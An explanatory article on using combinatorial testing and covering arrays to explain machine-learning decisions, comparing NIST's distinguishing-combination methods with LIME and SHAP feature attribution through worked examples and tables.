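# Combinatorial testing as a way to explain AI decisions, compared with feature attribution

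## Where the idea comes from: software faults and model decisions

In combinatorial testing, a software tester lists the inputs that can affect a program, gives each input a short list of values, and runs a set of tests in which every combination of a few values occurs at least once. Since 2019, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the University of Texas at Arlington and SBA Research, a research centre in Vienna, have used methods from this field to explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Their explanations are small combinations of input values, such as "four legs, not aquatic, toothless" for an animal that a model has labelled a reptile.

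Better-known tools such as LIME and SHAP use feature attribution, which gives each individual input a number for its share in the output. Combinatorial explanation can account for the same decision quite differently, partly because it grew out of the software tester's problem of finding which settings make a program fail.

### What it means to explain an output

A machine-learning model learns its decision rule from training data, whereas a programmer writes the rule for an ordinary program. Often nobody can read the rule from the finished model, so people ask for an explanation of what it does. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a NIST report by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), broadly defines an explanation as evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. For a loan application, the output is approval or denial, and an explanation is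 anything the system supplies about why it made that decision.

That definition sets no standard of quality, so Phillips and colleagues add separate requirements, including that the recipient can understand the explanation and that it correctly reflects how the system produced the output. They call the second requirement explanation accuracy and distinguish it from decision accuracy. When a bank's model refuses a loan, the explanation can be false even if the refusal was correct, or accurate even if the refusal was a mistake. People may assume that a short explanation is accurate because it is easy to understand.

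*A Combinatorial Approach to Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between local and global explanations. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the model refused a particular applicant, while a global explanation describes the model as a whole, such as how income affects its decisions. Global methods typically average over a whole data set. In *From Global to Regional Explanations* (2026), an article from the Munich research centre MCML, Giuseppe Casalicchio warns that a single global explanation can mislead when a model behaves differently across subgroups. If a higher income helped employees but hurt the self-employed, the average might show no effect of income. The combinatorial methods mostly produce local explanations, such as why a particular animal counts as a reptile or why a particular photograph received its label.

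### A failure that needs two settings

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), NIST's guide to the technique, uses the example of a program that reads a pressure and a volume to illustrate the tester's problem. If the pressure is below 10, the program checks whether the volume is above 300, and if so it runs a faulty line.

The program fails only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300 in the same test. It works with a pressure of 5 and a volume of 100, and also with a pressure of 20 and a volume of 400. A tester who starts from ordinary settings, say a pressure of 20 and a volume of 100, and changes only one of them in each test will never reach the fault.

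Pressure and volume are factors here. A factor is one input variable as the tester models it, with a finite list of values. A t-way combination is a choice of t factors with one value for each, so a 2-way combination triggers this failure. Trying every possible setting would find it, but that is rarely practical. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10<sup>20</sup> possible settings. Most budgets allow a few hundred tests. The tester therefore needs to know how many factors a failure usually involves.

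### The interaction rule

According to the 2010 guide, nobody had studied that question when NIST took it up in 1999. Researchers read reports of real failures and counted the conditions needed to reproduce each one. The table gives the results that Kuhn and colleagues collected in the guide. Each figure is the percentage of failures that took no more than the given number of factors to trigger.

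| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

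The medical devices and the network security software were products already in use. The browser and the server were early releases of Mozilla and Apache. The NASA database was a large distributed system for scientific data, still in development. TCAS is an aircraft collision-avoidance program.

Kuhn and colleagues call this pattern the interaction rule. A single factor or two factors together cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. No failure in these studies needed more than six. In a separate count of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, one factor was enough in 93 percent of cases, and none needed more than three.

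The data vary in quality. For the medical devices, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report that only 109 of 342 recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. The browser and server reports often left it unclear whether a condition was necessary or incidental. The researchers counted such conditions as necessary, so some of the high numbers may be too high. In the TCAS study, experimenters had planted the errors. The 2010 guide calls the evidence "not conclusive".

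If every failure in a program needs at most t factors to trigger it, then testing every t-way combination is about as good as testing everything. Testers can do this with a covering array, a table of tests in which each t-way combination appears at least once. However, nobody knows the right t in advance. Testing only pairs would have missed 30 percent of the server failures in the table and 47 percent of those in TCAS. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page last updated in 2024, still gives the range as one to six factors and adds that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

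The guide offers one possible reason why failures involve so few factors, based on a count of 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software. Of these, 74.1 percent depended on a single variable and 93.7 percent on one or two, though one condition involved 19. If programmers seldom write conditions on many variables, faults that depend on such conditions will also be rare. Most of the recorded failures needed more factors than this distribution would predict. Nested branches probably explain part of the difference, since the pressure and volume fault occurs only when two conditions of one variable each are met. The guide suggests that testing and use remove the simple faults first. The 2004 comparison fits this explanation badly, because failures in the medical devices already on the market took fewer conditions to trigger than failures in the systems under development.

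### From a failing test to a decision

Fault localisation is the task of finding which combination caused a test to fail. A basic approach is to list all the combinations in the failing tests, remove those that also occur in passing tests, and narrow down what remains.

Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2020), in *Combinatorial Methods for Explainable AI*, proposed treating a model's decision in the same way. A case that received the decision corresponds to a failing test, a case that did not corresponds to a passing test, and the reason for the decision corresponds to the combination that triggers the failure. To explain why a model calls a tortoise a reptile, they look for combinations of the tortoise's features that are absent, or very rare, among animals of other classes.

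Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw the analogy differently. They mask parts of a photograph, run the model again, and count a test as failing when the label changes. The combination of masked parts that triggers the failure shows which parts of the picture the original decision depended on. This method requires new runs of the model, while comparing existing cases requires only a table of inputs and outputs.

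The analogy is fairly strong because both problems involve a huge number of possible combinations, only a few of which matter, and both can be tackled from inputs and outputs alone. The 2010 guide recommends ordinary debugging when the source code is available and reserves combinatorial fault localisation for programs the tester cannot inspect. A neural network is almost as hard to inspect, even for its owner, who can print every weight and still not find the reason for a decision.

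The analogy between software faults and model decisions is weaker in two ways. A failing test departs from a specification, whereas a model's decision may be correct. A tester can also eventually find the faulty line of code, correct it and see the failure disappear, but a model has no faulty line whose repair would confirm the diagnosis. Confirmation matters because fault localisation seldom narrows the possible causes to one. The guide warns that it will usually identify many combinations, and that finding the exact one may take substantial further testing.

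The other difficulty is that the interaction rule may not hold for neural networks. All six systems in the table are conventional software, and the explanation based on branching conditions applies to code that branches. A neural network adds up many weighted inputs, and the fault data don't show that a few of them determine its decisions. This has to be tested for each model. In the image study, masking one or two segments was often enough to change the label, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues had to mask six in one photograph of a tiger.

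Kuhn and colleagues also argue for short combinations on psychological grounds, independent of software faults. They cite research in which people asked why one thing happened rather than another, and preferred explanations with few causes. A short combination found in reptiles and in no other class fits both preferences. The same research found that people preferred simple explanations even to more likely ones, so a reader's satisfaction with a three-feature explanation is poor evidence that it is accurate. Kuhn and colleagues did not test their explanations on people. In *An exploration of combinatorial testing-based approaches to fault localization for explainable AI*, Kampel, Simos and colleagues (2021) reviewed the combinatorial methods against properties that other researchers had proposed for explainable AI. They hypothesized that there may be a parallel between software testing, human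 cognition and brain capacity.

### Two meanings of "interaction"

The word "interaction" confuses testers and statisticians when they read each other's work. Testers use it to mean a joint condition on values, such as "pressure below 10 and volume above 300". *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) formally defines a t-way interaction as a set of t feature-value pairs. Under this definition, any case with those values contains the interaction, whether or not they have any effect.

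In statistics and much of the work on feature attribution, two features interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

Two hypothetical lenders use models that score applicants on whether they have a steady job and a clean payment record. Lender A approves applicants at 50 points and lender B at 25.

| Steady job | Clean record | Score at A | Decision at A | Score at B | Decision at B |
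|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | refuse | 0 | refuse |
| yes | no | 30 | refuse | 30 | approve |
| no | yes | 30 | refuse | 30 | approve |
| yes | yes | 60 | approve | 45 | approve |

Lender A approves only applicants with both features, so a tester would report the 2-way combination "steady job, clean record". But the score's departure from additivity is 60 − 30 − 30 + 0 = 0, so a statistician would report no interaction.

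Lender B is the reverse case. Either feature alone is enough for approval, so the tester finds two single-factor conditions and doesn't need a pair. But the score is not additive. The two features together score 45, which is 15 less than the sum of their separate scores (45 − 30 − 30 + 0 = −15), because they partly duplicate each other.

The result also depends on which output the analyst measures. If approval at lender A counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the same calculation on the decision gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, even though the score behind the decision showed no interaction. It is clearer to call the tester's joint condition a combination and the statistician's number an interaction score. The interaction rule is about combinations, so it does not predict that interaction scores for large groups of features will be small.

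### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output, with a sign for whether it pushed towards that output or against it. LIME, published in 2016, makes altered copies of an input, runs the model on them and works out which features are most strongly associated with the result. SHAP, from 2017, also runs the model on altered inputs, but divides the output among the features using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result. For the successful applicant at lender A, compared with someone who has neither feature, an attribution of the score would be 30 points for the job and 30 for the payment record. These numbers are correct, but they don't show that neither feature would have been enough alone. A combination shows that both were needed, but not how much each one contributed. That missing information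 matters more when an input has dozens of features that each shift the score a little.

### The work since 2019

This line of work began with *An Application of Combinatorial Methods for Explainability in Artificial Intelligence* (Kuhn and Kacker, 2019), a NIST draft for public comment dated 22 May 2019. It described a prototype tool called ComXAI. Kuhn and colleagues published the first conference paper, which contains the tortoise example, in October 2020. In 2021, Chandrasekaran and colleagues applied the approach to photographs instead of tables. For 44 of 50 images, they found parts whose removal changed the model's label.

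Two later papers build on this idea. In *DD-CAM*, Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2026) use delta debugging, another debugging technique, to find a small set of a vision model's internal units that is enough to preserve its prediction. In *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning*, presented in May, Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026) use combinations that distinguish one class from another to decide which features a model doesn't need. They report results comparable to those of principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for reducing the number of features.

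## Turning an input into factors and building the tests

A combinatorial explanation can only include factors that the analyst listed beforehand. If a bank's model uses an applicant's postcode but the analyst leaves postcodes out, the explanation will omit them however many tests are run. The method starts with an input model, which lists the factors, the values each can take and the combinations that cannot occur. The analyst then chooses a strength t, and a program generates tests that cover all allowed combinations of values for every set of t factors.

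An analyst who works from a table of existing cases doesn't need to generate tests, but still needs the input model, because it determines which cases count as containing the same combination.

### Table columns

A column that already holds a few categories, such as "employed" and "self-employed", can serve as a factor unchanged. A column of numbers usually can't, because almost every case has its own value. In the 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues say that testers must reduce such a variable to a few distinct values, which in practice means dividing its range into bins. NIST recommends fewer than about ten values per factor because the number of tests rises steeply with the number of values, though having hundreds of factors doesn't cause the same difficulty.

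A badly placed cut can hide a combination completely. Consider again the program that fails when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Suppose an analyst has 400 recorded runs, spread evenly over pressures from 0 to 40 and volumes from 0 to 600, and 50 of them failed. The analyst cuts the volume correctly at 300 but has to guess where to cut the pressure.

| Pressure cut at | Runs with low pressure and high volume | Failures among them | Failures in all other runs |
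|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 150 | 50 | 0 |

With the cut at 10, "low pressure, high volume" occurs in every failing run and in no passing run. A cut at 20 puts 50 passing runs into the same combination. A method that rejects any combination found in a passing run will then miss the cause. A method that allows some passing runs would keep the combination, because it occurs in only 50 of the 350 passing runs. With the cut at 5, the combination always fails but accounts for only half of the failures.

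New tests have a related problem, because the tester has to pick one value to represent each bin. If the bin is "pressure below 20" and the tester picks 15, no test will fail. If the tester picks 5, every test with a high volume will fail, and the tester will wrongly report that any pressure below 20 is dangerous.

For ordinary software, NIST advises testers to measure what share of the code's branches their tests execute, and to revise the values or raise the strength if it is not close to 100 percent. This is only a partial check, and it doesn't help much with a neural network, which performs nearly the same arithmetic on every input. The analyst can at least move the cuts and see whether the tests identify the same combination again.

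### Images

Single pixels make poor factors because there are too many of them and a combination of three pixel values means nothing to a reader. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead divided each photograph into segments with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Each segment became a factor with two values, kept or masked (all its pixels set to black). They capped the number of segments at 25. More segments allow a finer explanation but require more runs of the model. If a segment includes both part of an animal's ear and the background behind it, the tests cannot separate their effects.

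Another option is to describe the whole image with a few properties. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) did this for handwritten digits in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. Their factors were the digit itself, whether it has a closed loop, its average brightness (grouped into four bins), and its position in an autoencoder's map of the images. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. They rotated the digits and measured the share of value pairs from the upright images that no longer occurred. This share rose from 4 percent at 15 degrees to 28 percent at 90 degrees, while the accuracy of a network trained on upright digits fell from 95 to 17 percent.

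When Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder factor, the relationship between missing pairs and errors disappeared. Rotation had ruined the network's accuracy, but it hardly affects loops or brightness, so the remaining factors could not capture it. Each of these factors looks reasonable by itself, and only the experiment showed that together they were not enough.

### Text

An analyst can treat a text like a segmented image, with one on/off factor for each word or sentence. Using words allows finer explanations, but removing them easily produces broken or misleading text. For example, removing "not" from "the payment was not late" reverses its meaning. Removing whole sentences usually leaves the text readable, but a changed output then shows only that something in the sentence mattered.

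For prompts, the factors can also be attributes such as language, length, tone, or whether the prompt includes an example. Someone then has to write a prompt for each row of the test table. These prompts can read naturally, but a polite version and a blunt version of a request also differ in their exact words, so a different answer may be due to the wording rather than the politeness.

### Forbidden combinations

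Some combinations make no sense. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a word processor in which text cannot be both subscript and superscript. In a loan application, an age of 17 rules out 20 years of employment. The analyst writes such rules into the input model as constraints, and the generator avoids tests that break them. Constraints are common in industry, and NIST says that support for them helped make combinatorial testing practical there.

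### How few tests are enough

With k factors of v values each, there are C(k, t) × v<sup>t</sup> possible t-way combinations. C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k, and each choice has v<sup>t</sup> settings.

A photograph with 20 segments that are either masked or kept has 2<sup>20</sup> = 1,048,576 possible versions. It has C(20, 2) = 190 pairs of segments with four settings each, or 760 two-way combinations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues covered all of them with 12 tests. This is possible because each test sets all 20 segments at once and therefore covers 190 combinations.

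The smallest interesting covering array has three on/off factors, A, B and C, and four tests. Each of the three pairs of factors has four possible settings, so the array has to cover 3 × 4 = 12 combinations.

| Test | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Every column of pairs contains 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the array covers all 12. It needs at least four tests because a single pair of factors has four combinations. But the array includes only four of the eight possible triples, and 111 is not one of them. If 1 means "masked" and the model changes its label only when all three parts are masked, these tests will miss the change.

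For pairs of on/off factors, mathematicians have known the exact minimum number of tests since about 1970. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives it as the smallest n for which C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) is at least k, where k is the number of factors and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. For 20 segments, n = 7 gives only 15 and n = 8 gives 35, so eight tests would have been enough in the image study. The software documentation *Covering arrays* (Dwyer and Stevens, 2022) includes a program that builds this eight-test array and another that checks it.

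Each segment gets a different column of eight digits, one for each test, that starts with 0 and contains exactly four 1s. In the first test, every pair of segments has the setting 00. Because any two columns are different but have the same number of 1s, each has a 1 somewhere the other has a 0, which gives 01 and 10. Both columns also have four 1s in the remaining seven tests, so they must both have a 1 in at least one test, which gives 11.

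The minimum number of tests grows very slowly with the number of factors. By the same formula, a text of 200 words needs 11 tests, and 18 tests cover every pair among 24,310 factors. Lawrence and colleagues report that for any fixed strength t, the smallest on/off array grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of factors, k. With more than two values per factor, generators produce arrays whose size is roughly proportional to v<sup>t</sup> log k, where v is the number of values. Lei, Kacker and colleagues, in *IPOG*, cite a set of 180 tests that covers all pairs among 20 factors with ten values each.

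### Choosing the strength

Raising t increases the number of tests much more than adding factors does. The table shows the fewest tests needed for ten on/off factors, which have 1,024 possible settings. The counts come from Lawrence and colleagues, who give a range where nobody knew the exact minimum in 2011.

| Strength t | Combinations to cover | Fewest tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 6 |
| 3 | 960 | 12 |
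| 4 | 3,360 | 24 |
| 5 | 8,064 | 48 to 56 |
| 6 | 13,440 | 96 to 116 |

For conventional software, the failure data suggest a strength t between two and six. No comparable data exist for neural networks, so the analyst has to choose t mostly by budget. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used t = 2 and suggested that a higher strength might help with the images they could not explain.

Random tests usually cover a large share of the combinations, but covering the last few takes many more tests. In the 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues report that 151 tests can cover all 3-way combinations of ten factors with four values each, whereas purely random tests need more than 900.

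### The IPOG algorithm

Finding the smallest test set is hard, except in special cases such as pairs of on/off factors. *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, a set of slides on NIST's website, describes the problem as NP-complete even for pairs, so a fast method that works for every case is unlikely to exist. Practical tools therefore aim for a small test set without guaranteeing the smallest.

IPOG, the algorithm of Lei and colleagues, adds one factor at a time:

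1. Put the factors in any order and write one test for every combination of values of the first t factors.
2. Take the next factor and list every t-way combination that includes it and t − 1 of the earlier factors.
3. Give each existing test a value for the new factor, each time choosing the value that covers the most combinations still on the list. Cross those off. Lei and colleagues call this horizontal growth.
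4. Fit each remaining combination into a test that still has free positions, or add a new test for it. This is vertical growth. A new test fixes only the values that the combination needs and leaves the others free.
5. Go back to step 2 until every factor is in.

This example adapts one from *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, replacing its abstract letters with details of a loan application. Job and payment record have two values each, and loan size has three. For t = 2, the algorithm starts with the four combinations of job and payment record, then adds loan size.

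| Test | Steady job | Payment record | Loan size | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | clean | small | horizontal |
| 2 | yes | missed payments | medium | horizontal |
| 3 | no | clean | large | horizontal |
| 4 | no | missed payments | small | horizontal |
| 5 | no | clean | medium | vertical |
| 6 | yes | missed payments | large | vertical |

After the first four tests, four pairs are missing: a steady job with a large loan, no job with a medium loan, a clean record with a medium loan, and missed payments with a large loan. Two more tests cover all four. Six tests is the minimum, because job and loan size alone have six combinations.

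The resulting test set is not always minimal. Lei and colleagues also work through a 3-way example with three on/off factors and a fourth factor of three values. Eight tests cover the first three factors. The fourth adds 36 combinations, of which horizontal growth covers 24, and six more tests cover the rest. That makes 14 tests, while at least 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 are needed. The original algorithm takes the leftover combinations in an arbitrary order. Kacker, Kuhn and Lei (2015), in *Improving IPOG's Vertical Growth Based on a Graph Coloring Scheme*, chose the order more carefully and needed fewer tests for many real systems.

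NIST distributes ACTS, a free covering array generator, and lists IPOG and its variants among the project's results. On the project page, updated in February 2026, NIST lists 3.3 as the latest version and reports more than 4,500 corporate and university users. The user enters the factors, values and constraints and chooses t, and ACTS returns a table of tests. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used ACTS to generate their 12 tests. That is four more than the minimum, but the extra tests add little work because each is one run of an image classifier. They then turned each row into a picture by blacking out the corresponding segments.

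### Measuring the coverage of existing cases

Often the analyst cannot choose the cases, for example when the only data are last year's loan decisions. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to measure the share of t-way combinations that a set of cases contains, however the set was assembled.

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) gives an example with four on/off factors. Each of the six pairs of factors has four combinations of values, which makes 24 two-way combinations in total. The example's test set contains 19 of them, so its coverage is 19/24, or 79 percent.

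| Pair of factors | Missing settings | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 11 | 75% |
| a and c | 11 | 75% |
| a and d | 10 | 75% |
| b and c | 01, 10 | 50% |
| b and d | none | 100% |
| c and d | none | 100% |

The overall figure does not show the most serious gap, which is that b and c never take the settings 01 or 10 and so have the same value in every test. These tests cannot separate the effect of b from that of c for any model, and an explanation that names b could just as well name c. It is therefore better to report the coverage of each pair as well as the total. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker do this by stating what share of the pairs reaches a given level of coverage. In this example, all six pairs reach 50 percent, five reach 75 percent and two are complete.

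Gaps in the training data can also help predict errors. Cody and colleagues tested a network on rotated digits. At 45 degrees, it recognised 49 percent of the digits whose pairs of values all occurred in its training images, but only 18 percent of those with at least one new pair.

### Masked inputs and the choice of baseline

Pairwise arrays mask many segments at once. In the eight-test array for 20 segments, one test masks nothing and the other seven mask between 11 and 12 segments on average. Few training photographs look like that, so the model's answer may depend on the black patches as much as on the missing content. In the worked example by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, eight of the 12 test pictures changed label. Masking only two segments at a time would keep the pictures much closer to the original but take 190 tests.

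LIME and SHAP share this problem because they also run the model on inputs with parts replaced. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how such inputs can fall outside the training distribution and distort the predictions, so a model may misclassify an input even though the relevant features are still there. The paper measures the distortion by how far the overall mix of predicted classes shifts when features are missing, and proposes a calibration method, MCal, to correct the shift. Correcting the overall mix does not guarantee that the model will classify a particular masked picture correctly.

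The baseline, the values that stand for "feature absent", also matters. In one photograph from the image study, blacking out a single segment changed the label from "white stork" to "black stork". Chandrasekaran and colleagues count this as removing a segment, but painting part of a white bird black may have added the feature that the model responded to. Testing a different fill colour would help to settle which it was.

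No fill is neutral for every picture. *Hide and Seek* (2026) compares several. Blurring destroys detail but mostly preserves a region's average colour. Black and white fills remove both colour and structure, though a black fill barely changes a region that was already nearly black. A hue shift changes only the colour. *Hide and Seek* therefore selects the alteration separately for each visual concept. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) uses 11 alternatives, including random noise, average colours and shuffled pixels, to examine how baselines affect the metrics used to judge explanations.

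In two papers from 2026, the choice of baseline appeared to make little difference to some results. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) estimates Shapley values and interaction scores for models that take graphs as input. With baselines of zero, one and the average, its Shapley values had a similarity of at least 0.976 out of 1 to the exact values. Interaction scores were less accurate, at about 0.87 for zero and the average and 0.72 for one. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains networks that solve physical equations, found no meaningful difference in faithfulness between zero and the average in two test problems.

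But both papers compared each set of estimates with exact or reference values for the same baseline. Their results show that a method can compute its scores about equally well under different baselines, but they don't show that the baselines lead to the same explanation. In the *TN-SHAP-G* experiment, the model's output varied about 30 times as much across masked inputs with a baseline of one. *OperatorSHAP* recommends choosing the baseline case by case, and using an average where zero is not physically valid, as with density.

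Tabular data has a similar problem. If SHAP replaces an applicant's age but keeps the employment history, it can create a 17-year-old with 20 years of work experience. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in absent features: drawing values at random, drawing them conditionally on other features, or generating them from the causal structure of the data. Random draws can easily produce impossible cases. The other two methods are safer but require knowing how the features depend on each other.

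An analyst using a covering array can forbid impossible combinations, but has to do so before generating the tests. Suppose that A = 1 and B = 1 cannot occur together in the four-test array above. Deleting row 110 afterwards would also remove the only test of two possible pairs, A = 1 with C = 0 and B = 1 with C = 0. Covering the 11 remaining pairs takes five tests, for example 000, 011, 101, 100 and 010. Constraints exclude only the combinations the analyst thought to forbid, and the tests can still include applicants who are possible but implausible.

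An analyst who compares recorded cases avoids masks, fill values and impossible rows, because every row describes something that happened. However, the analyst must accept any gaps in the records, including factors that always change together.

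## Contrasting the combinations found inside and outside a class

To compare recorded cases, an analyst first divides them into a class set, which contains the cases that received the decision in question, and a non-class set, which contains the rest. NIST's researchers call a combination distinguishing if it occurs in the class set but is absent from, or much rarer in, the non-class set.

To explain a single case, the analyst:

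1. lists the case's values one at a time and removes each value that also occurs in the non-class set
2. if nothing is left, lists the case's pairs of values and removes each pair that occurs together in a non-class case
3. goes on to triples and larger combinations until at least one is left
4. reports whatever is left as the explanation.

A case with 16 features has 16 single values, 120 pairs and 560 triples, which a computer can check against a few hundred other cases almost instantly. With 100 features there are 161,700 triples and about 1.2 billion six-way combinations.

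### The tortoise example

Kuhn and colleagues used ComXAI to explain why a tortoise called Testudo counts as a reptile. Their database describes each animal by 15 yes/no features and its number of legs. Testudo lays eggs, has a backbone, a tail and four legs, and is about the size of a cat. It has no hair, feathers, teeth or fins, and the database lists it as a land animal.

| Testudo's features | Share of non-reptiles with the same features |
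|---|---|
| no feathers | 79.2% |
| no hair | 55.2% |
| no milk, four legs | 5.2% |
| toothless, four legs | 2.1% |
| not aquatic, toothless, four legs | none |
| lays eggs, not aquatic, four legs | none |

No single feature or pair of features is unique to reptiles, but six of Testudo's 560 triples are, including the two in the table. The paper prints the third row as "milk-producing", which must be a mistake, because Testudo produces no milk.

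Kuhn and colleagues contrast these triples with the three features that individually separate reptiles best: four legs, no teeth and cat size. They say that many animals in the database have all three, but at most two non-reptiles can. The published percentages all fit a set of 96 non-reptiles, in which 2.1 percent is two animals. A single non-reptile with all three features is still enough for their argument, because the triple is then not unique to reptiles. Combining the three best single features would therefore fail to separate the classes.

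The paper calls the database Animals with Attributes, but the features and the count suggest that it is the small Zoo data set from the UCI Machine Learning Repository. In a data set that small, whether a triple is unique can depend on very few animals. The two toothless, four-legged non-reptiles must both be aquatic, or "not aquatic, toothless, four legs" would not be unique. An echidna is a mammal that lays eggs, lives on land, and has four legs and no teeth. If one echidna were added to the database, neither triple in the table would still be unique.

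Both triples also require four legs, so neither can apply to a snake. This is acceptable in a local explanation, which only has to account for Testudo. But Kuhn and colleagues also suggest joining the six triples with "or" to make a rule like those in an expert system. If the other four triples also require four legs, that rule will never classify a snake as a reptile. The rule in the paper concludes that the animal's genus is Testudo, which the data don't support, because the triples separate reptiles from other animals, and many lizards also have four legs, live on land and lay eggs.

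The paper also notes that a decision tree for the same data uses more features than the triples. The comparison is uneven because the tree has to classify every animal in the database, while the triples only have to distinguish one tortoise from the non-reptiles.

### How much rarer is rare enough

Requiring a combination to be completely absent from the non-class set can be too strict. A single mislabelled case can eliminate a good explanation, and some combinations are strong evidence without being conclusive. Kuhn and colleagues mention network intrusions, where certain combinations of values in the data packets may be much more common in attacks but also occur in ordinary traffic. Their June 2021 draft therefore sets a threshold, T. A combination is distinguishing if

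occurrences in the class set > T × occurrences in the non-class set.

The draft recommends T = 0 for deterministic software, where the same input always gives the same result, but this has the opposite of the intended effect. With T = 0 the right-hand side is always zero, so every combination found in the class set passes, even one that occurs three times there and 50 times outside it. To admit only combinations that are absent from the non-class set, T has to be at least the number of cases in the class set. A combination that occurs even once outside would then have to occur inside more times than there are cases in the class set, which is impossible.

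Raw counts can also be misleading when the two sets differ in size. Suppose a class set has 5 cases and a non-class set has 96, and a combination occurs in all 5 class cases and in 6 non-class cases. The combination has a higher count outside the class, but it occurs in 100 percent of class cases and about 6 percent of non-class cases, so it is 16 times as common inside the class.

Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) corrected both problems in *Combination Frequency Differencing*, a second NIST draft from December of that year. They replaced the counts with shares and noted that T will normally be 1 or greater. With T = 4, a combination found in 20 percent of the non-class cases must occur in more than 80 percent of the class cases to qualify. They did not recommend a general value for T, which ranged from 1 to 15 in their experiments.

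### Minimal combinations

If "toothless, four legs, not aquatic" is unique to reptiles, so is every larger combination of Testudo's features that includes it. Each unique triple is part of 13 four-way combinations, each of which adds a feature the explanation doesn't need. A distinguishing combination is minimal if no smaller part of it is distinguishing, and NIST's tool can filter out those that aren't minimal.

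The June draft illustrates this with four on/off factors, a, b, c and d. The class set is 0110 and 1001, and the non-class set is 0010, 0000 and 1001. Kuhn and colleagues give "a = 0, b = 1" as a minimal combination, but b = 1 is distinguishing by itself because b is 0 in every non-class case.

The example works if the last non-class case is 1101 instead. Every factor then takes both values in the non-class set, so no single value is distinguishing. The table shows the results of checking the six pairs in the class case 0110.

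| Pair | Values in 0110 | Non-class cases with the same values |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 01 | none |
| a and c | 01 | 0010 |
| a and d | 00 | 0010 and 0000 |
| b and c | 11 | none |
| b and d | 10 | none |
| c and d | 10 | 0010 |

Three pairs are minimal distinguishing combinations. Three of the four triples in 0110 are also distinguishing, but each contains one of these pairs, so the filter removes them. This leaves the analyst with three equally short explanations for one case and no basis in the data for preferring any of them. None of the three applies to 1001, the other member of the class.

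Adding a value to a distinguishing combination is guaranteed to give another distinguishing combination only when the rule requires complete absence from the non-class set and the larger combination still occurs in the class set. The draft makes the claim without these conditions. Suppose a lender approved 100 applicants and refused 100. A steady job occurs in 80 of the approved cases and 10 of the refused ones, so it is eight times as common among the approved. A steady job together with missed payments might occur in 5 approved cases and 9 refused ones. At any threshold of 1 or more, the single value can pass while the pair fails. An analyst who uses a threshold therefore has to check the larger combinations separately.

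### Combinations that are unique by chance

A combination can be absent from the non-class set simply because the set is small. The June draft includes a table of eight animals, two of them birds, in which having no fur, laying eggs and being red each occur only among the birds. Egg-laying is sensible to mention in an explanation, but being red is exclusive to birds here only because the table's one red animal happens to be a bird.

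Larger combinations are more likely to be unique by luck. Suppose that a case has 16 yes/no features and the non-class set has 96 cases, as in the tortoise example, but that fair coin flips decided every value, so there is no real pattern to find. Each non-class case has a 1 in 8 chance of sharing a given triple, so the chance that all 96 lack it is (7/8)<sup>96</sup>, or about 0.0000027. The case has 560 triples, so the expected number that are unique by luck is about 0.0015. For combinations of size t, the expected number is C(16, t) × (1 − 1/2<sup>t</sup>)<sup>96</sup>.

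| Size t | Combinations in the case | Chance that a given one is absent from all 96 | Expected number absent by luck | Non-class cases needed to bring this below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 560 | 0.0003% | 0.002 | 48 |
| 4 | 1,820 | 0.2% | 4 | 117 |
| 5 | 4,368 | 4.7% | 207 | 265 |
| 6 | 8,008 | 22% | 1,766 | 571 |

The method raises t until some combinations remain. With 96 non-class cases, this will nearly always happen by t = 5 even if the features have nothing to do with the decision, so finding a combination is not by itself evidence that its features matter. The strength of the evidence depends on the combination's size and the number of non-class cases that could have ruled it out.

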